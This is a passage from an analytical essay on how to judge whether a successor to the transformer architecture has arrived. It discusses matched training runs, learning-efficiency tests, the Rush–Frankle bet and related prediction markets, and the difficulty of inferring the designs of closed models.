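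The claim that another architecture will replace the transformer needs two kinds of evidence. One is adoption in the most capable models. A single release isn't enough, because a company can reverse its decision, as MiniMax did when it returned to full attention. Several companies would have to use the design in their best models and keep it in the next generation. The design would then be a successor in practice, but they might have chosen it to save memory when running the model, so its adoption wouldn't show that it learns better.

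The other kind of evidence is matched training runs, in which a transformer and its proposed successor are trained on the same data and tuned equally hard, ideally by groups with no stake in the result. The runs should cover at least a hundredfold range of computation, test exact recall and long inputs, and report how much computation the finished models need to run. A steady gain over the transformer would support switching if it was large enough to cover the cost. A gain that grew with computation would be much stronger evidence of a change like the one in 2017, and a gain that shrank would suggest that the new design is useful mainly for small models.

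The comparison between Olmo 3 and its hybrid counterpart comes close to this standard at one model size, though the same organisation built both models and ran the comparison. At the frontier, a matched comparison would require a company to pay for a second enormous training run just to confirm that the other design was worse. Few companies have a reason to do that, so outsiders will probably have to extrapolate from smaller models.

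A design that does better than the transformer in matched training runs might still go unused, because existing chips and software favour the transformer. A design could also become widely adopted because it is convenient to run, even if it has no advantage in training.

Neither kind of evidence would show that models had found a new way of learning, since a recurrent network can learn by next-token prediction and backpropagation just as a transformer does. A more relevant test would limit a model's training to 100 million words and check whether it matches people on grammar. Small models already score close to individual readers on BLiMP, so the test should also include constructions they still get wrong, such as questions formed from complex sentences. None of the training text should come from a larger model, since that model would have learned from far more than 100 million words.

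A second test is whether the learner gets more from each new example as it learns. The acceleration exponent in Frank's study was over 10 for children and about 1 for GPT-2. A model that reached even 3 or 4 would be interesting if the acceleration came from what it had learned. A training schedule that gives the model more text or larger updates over time could produce a similar curve.

Learning should also last. Someone could teach a model one firm's procedures in January, another subject in February, and so on for a year, then test it on everything in December without putting the old material back in its input. The model should retain the January material, state its facts in either direction, and be as good at mathematics as it was before. The test should allow replay, since brains appear to use it, but the results should include how much old material the system stores and how much computation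 it uses to go over it.

A transformer with a new training method might pass all of these tests. That would support people who think current training is transitional, but not those who blame the architecture. A hybrid architecture could also become standard in frontier models without passing any of the tests.

### The Rush–Frankle bet

Jonathan Frankle has a public bet with Sasha Rush that a "Transformer-like model" will still be the best at most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the same question, reproduces the bet's wording.

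Rush explained his side in October 2022 on the podcast of Stanford's CS224U course. He had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model that Albert Gu worked on before Mamba, and he wanted to believe that a small academic lab could still come up with something radically new. But he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Training a very large model requires years of planning, so he expected companies to avoid risky changes even if a better architecture existed. He called it a bet about the sociology of science as well as language processing.

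The proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like". One trader on the Manifold market complained that the bet's page gave no details. Another reported asking Rush about models with specialised sub-networks, and Rush answered that such a model counts as a transformer if its sub-networks are transformers. When the podcast's host asked about diffusion, Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built mostly from self-attention would count, and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle. A trader's question about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention and Mamba layers, didn't get a clear answer.

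Other markets have dealt with this problem by writing stricter rules, but those rules conflict with each other. For example, if Kimi K3, whose layers are mostly recurrent, led most benchmarks on the resolution date, the markets could resolve differently.

- One Manifold market on whether transformers will lose their dominance says that hybrids with transformer components don't count as a loss.
- Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* requires a rival to differ from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and awards close calls to the transformer. K3 would probably fall short.
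- Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* accepts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components", so K3 could qualify if it were also significantly better than earlier models in some important respect.

The same model could therefore support the claim that transformers still dominate and the claim that architecture has advanced significantly.

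On the forecasting site Metaculus, the users will_aldred and elifland asked whether transformers will still lead on most language-processing benchmarks at the bet's deadline. The table gives the probabilities that they will.

| Date of forecast | Site | Probability | People forecasting or trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 13 |
| 2025 | Metaculus | 90% | 16 |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 126 |
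| November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 20 |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 129 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus | 98% | 20 |

Some of the rise on Metaculus probably reflects the approaching deadline, which left less time for a new architecture to take over. Manifold's much lower figure in April 2026 is harder to explain. Traders there may have worried about how hybrids would be counted, or may not have bothered to correct the price because the market uses play money. One trader gave up a bet against the transformer because he expected researchers to concentrate on reward training instead of new architectures.

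If Frankle wins, we will know only that nothing clearly different from the transformer has taken over by the deadline. The transformer might still not be the best possible design, and most layers in the leading models might not even use ordinary attention. A win for Rush would be more informative, because a rival design would have succeeded despite the caution that he expected to protect the transformer.

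### Models whose design is secret

The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the adoption test has been met. The same problem could affect the bet if the models at the top of most benchmarks are closed. A company can also keep a well-known name like GPT, in which the "T" stands for "transformer", after changing the design.

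People outside these companies can measure how a model behaves. If the time it takes to write each token hardly increases with input length, the model probably doesn't use full attention in every layer. But it could be using recurrence or sparse attention, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does. A company can also change response times by using more chips or serving fewer people at once.

Testing exact recall has a similar limit. A million random tokens contain roughly 2 megabytes of information, and Kimi K3's recurrent layers have a fixed state of about 54 megabytes on each chip, so in principle a recurrent model could copy the whole text without attention. Perfect copying would be good evidence of attention only if recurrent models remained as bad at using their memory as they have been so far. Failing to copy the text wouldn't prove that a model was recurrent, because compressed attention can also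 lose details.

Rapid improvement is even weaker evidence of a new architecture. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers with specialised sub-networks, each trained with more computation than the last. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Since the design doesn't change, the apparent progress comes from the added computation and the old baseline. A closed model that suddenly does much better could likewise have had more computation, better data or more reward training.

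Published designs are a better guide, even though they come from other companies. Developers of large open models such as Kimi K3 face many of the same costs and have to show that their choices work. If several of them adopted the same design and narrowed the performance gap with closed models without using more computation, that would be good evidence for the design, whatever the closed models used. Press reports and staff moves can suggest what a developer of closed models is working on, but they rarely show how much of a finished model has changed.

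The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no successor exists. Google published the transformer in the year it was invented, and its competitors built their businesses on it. A company that found a design whose advantage over the transformer grew with computation would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.
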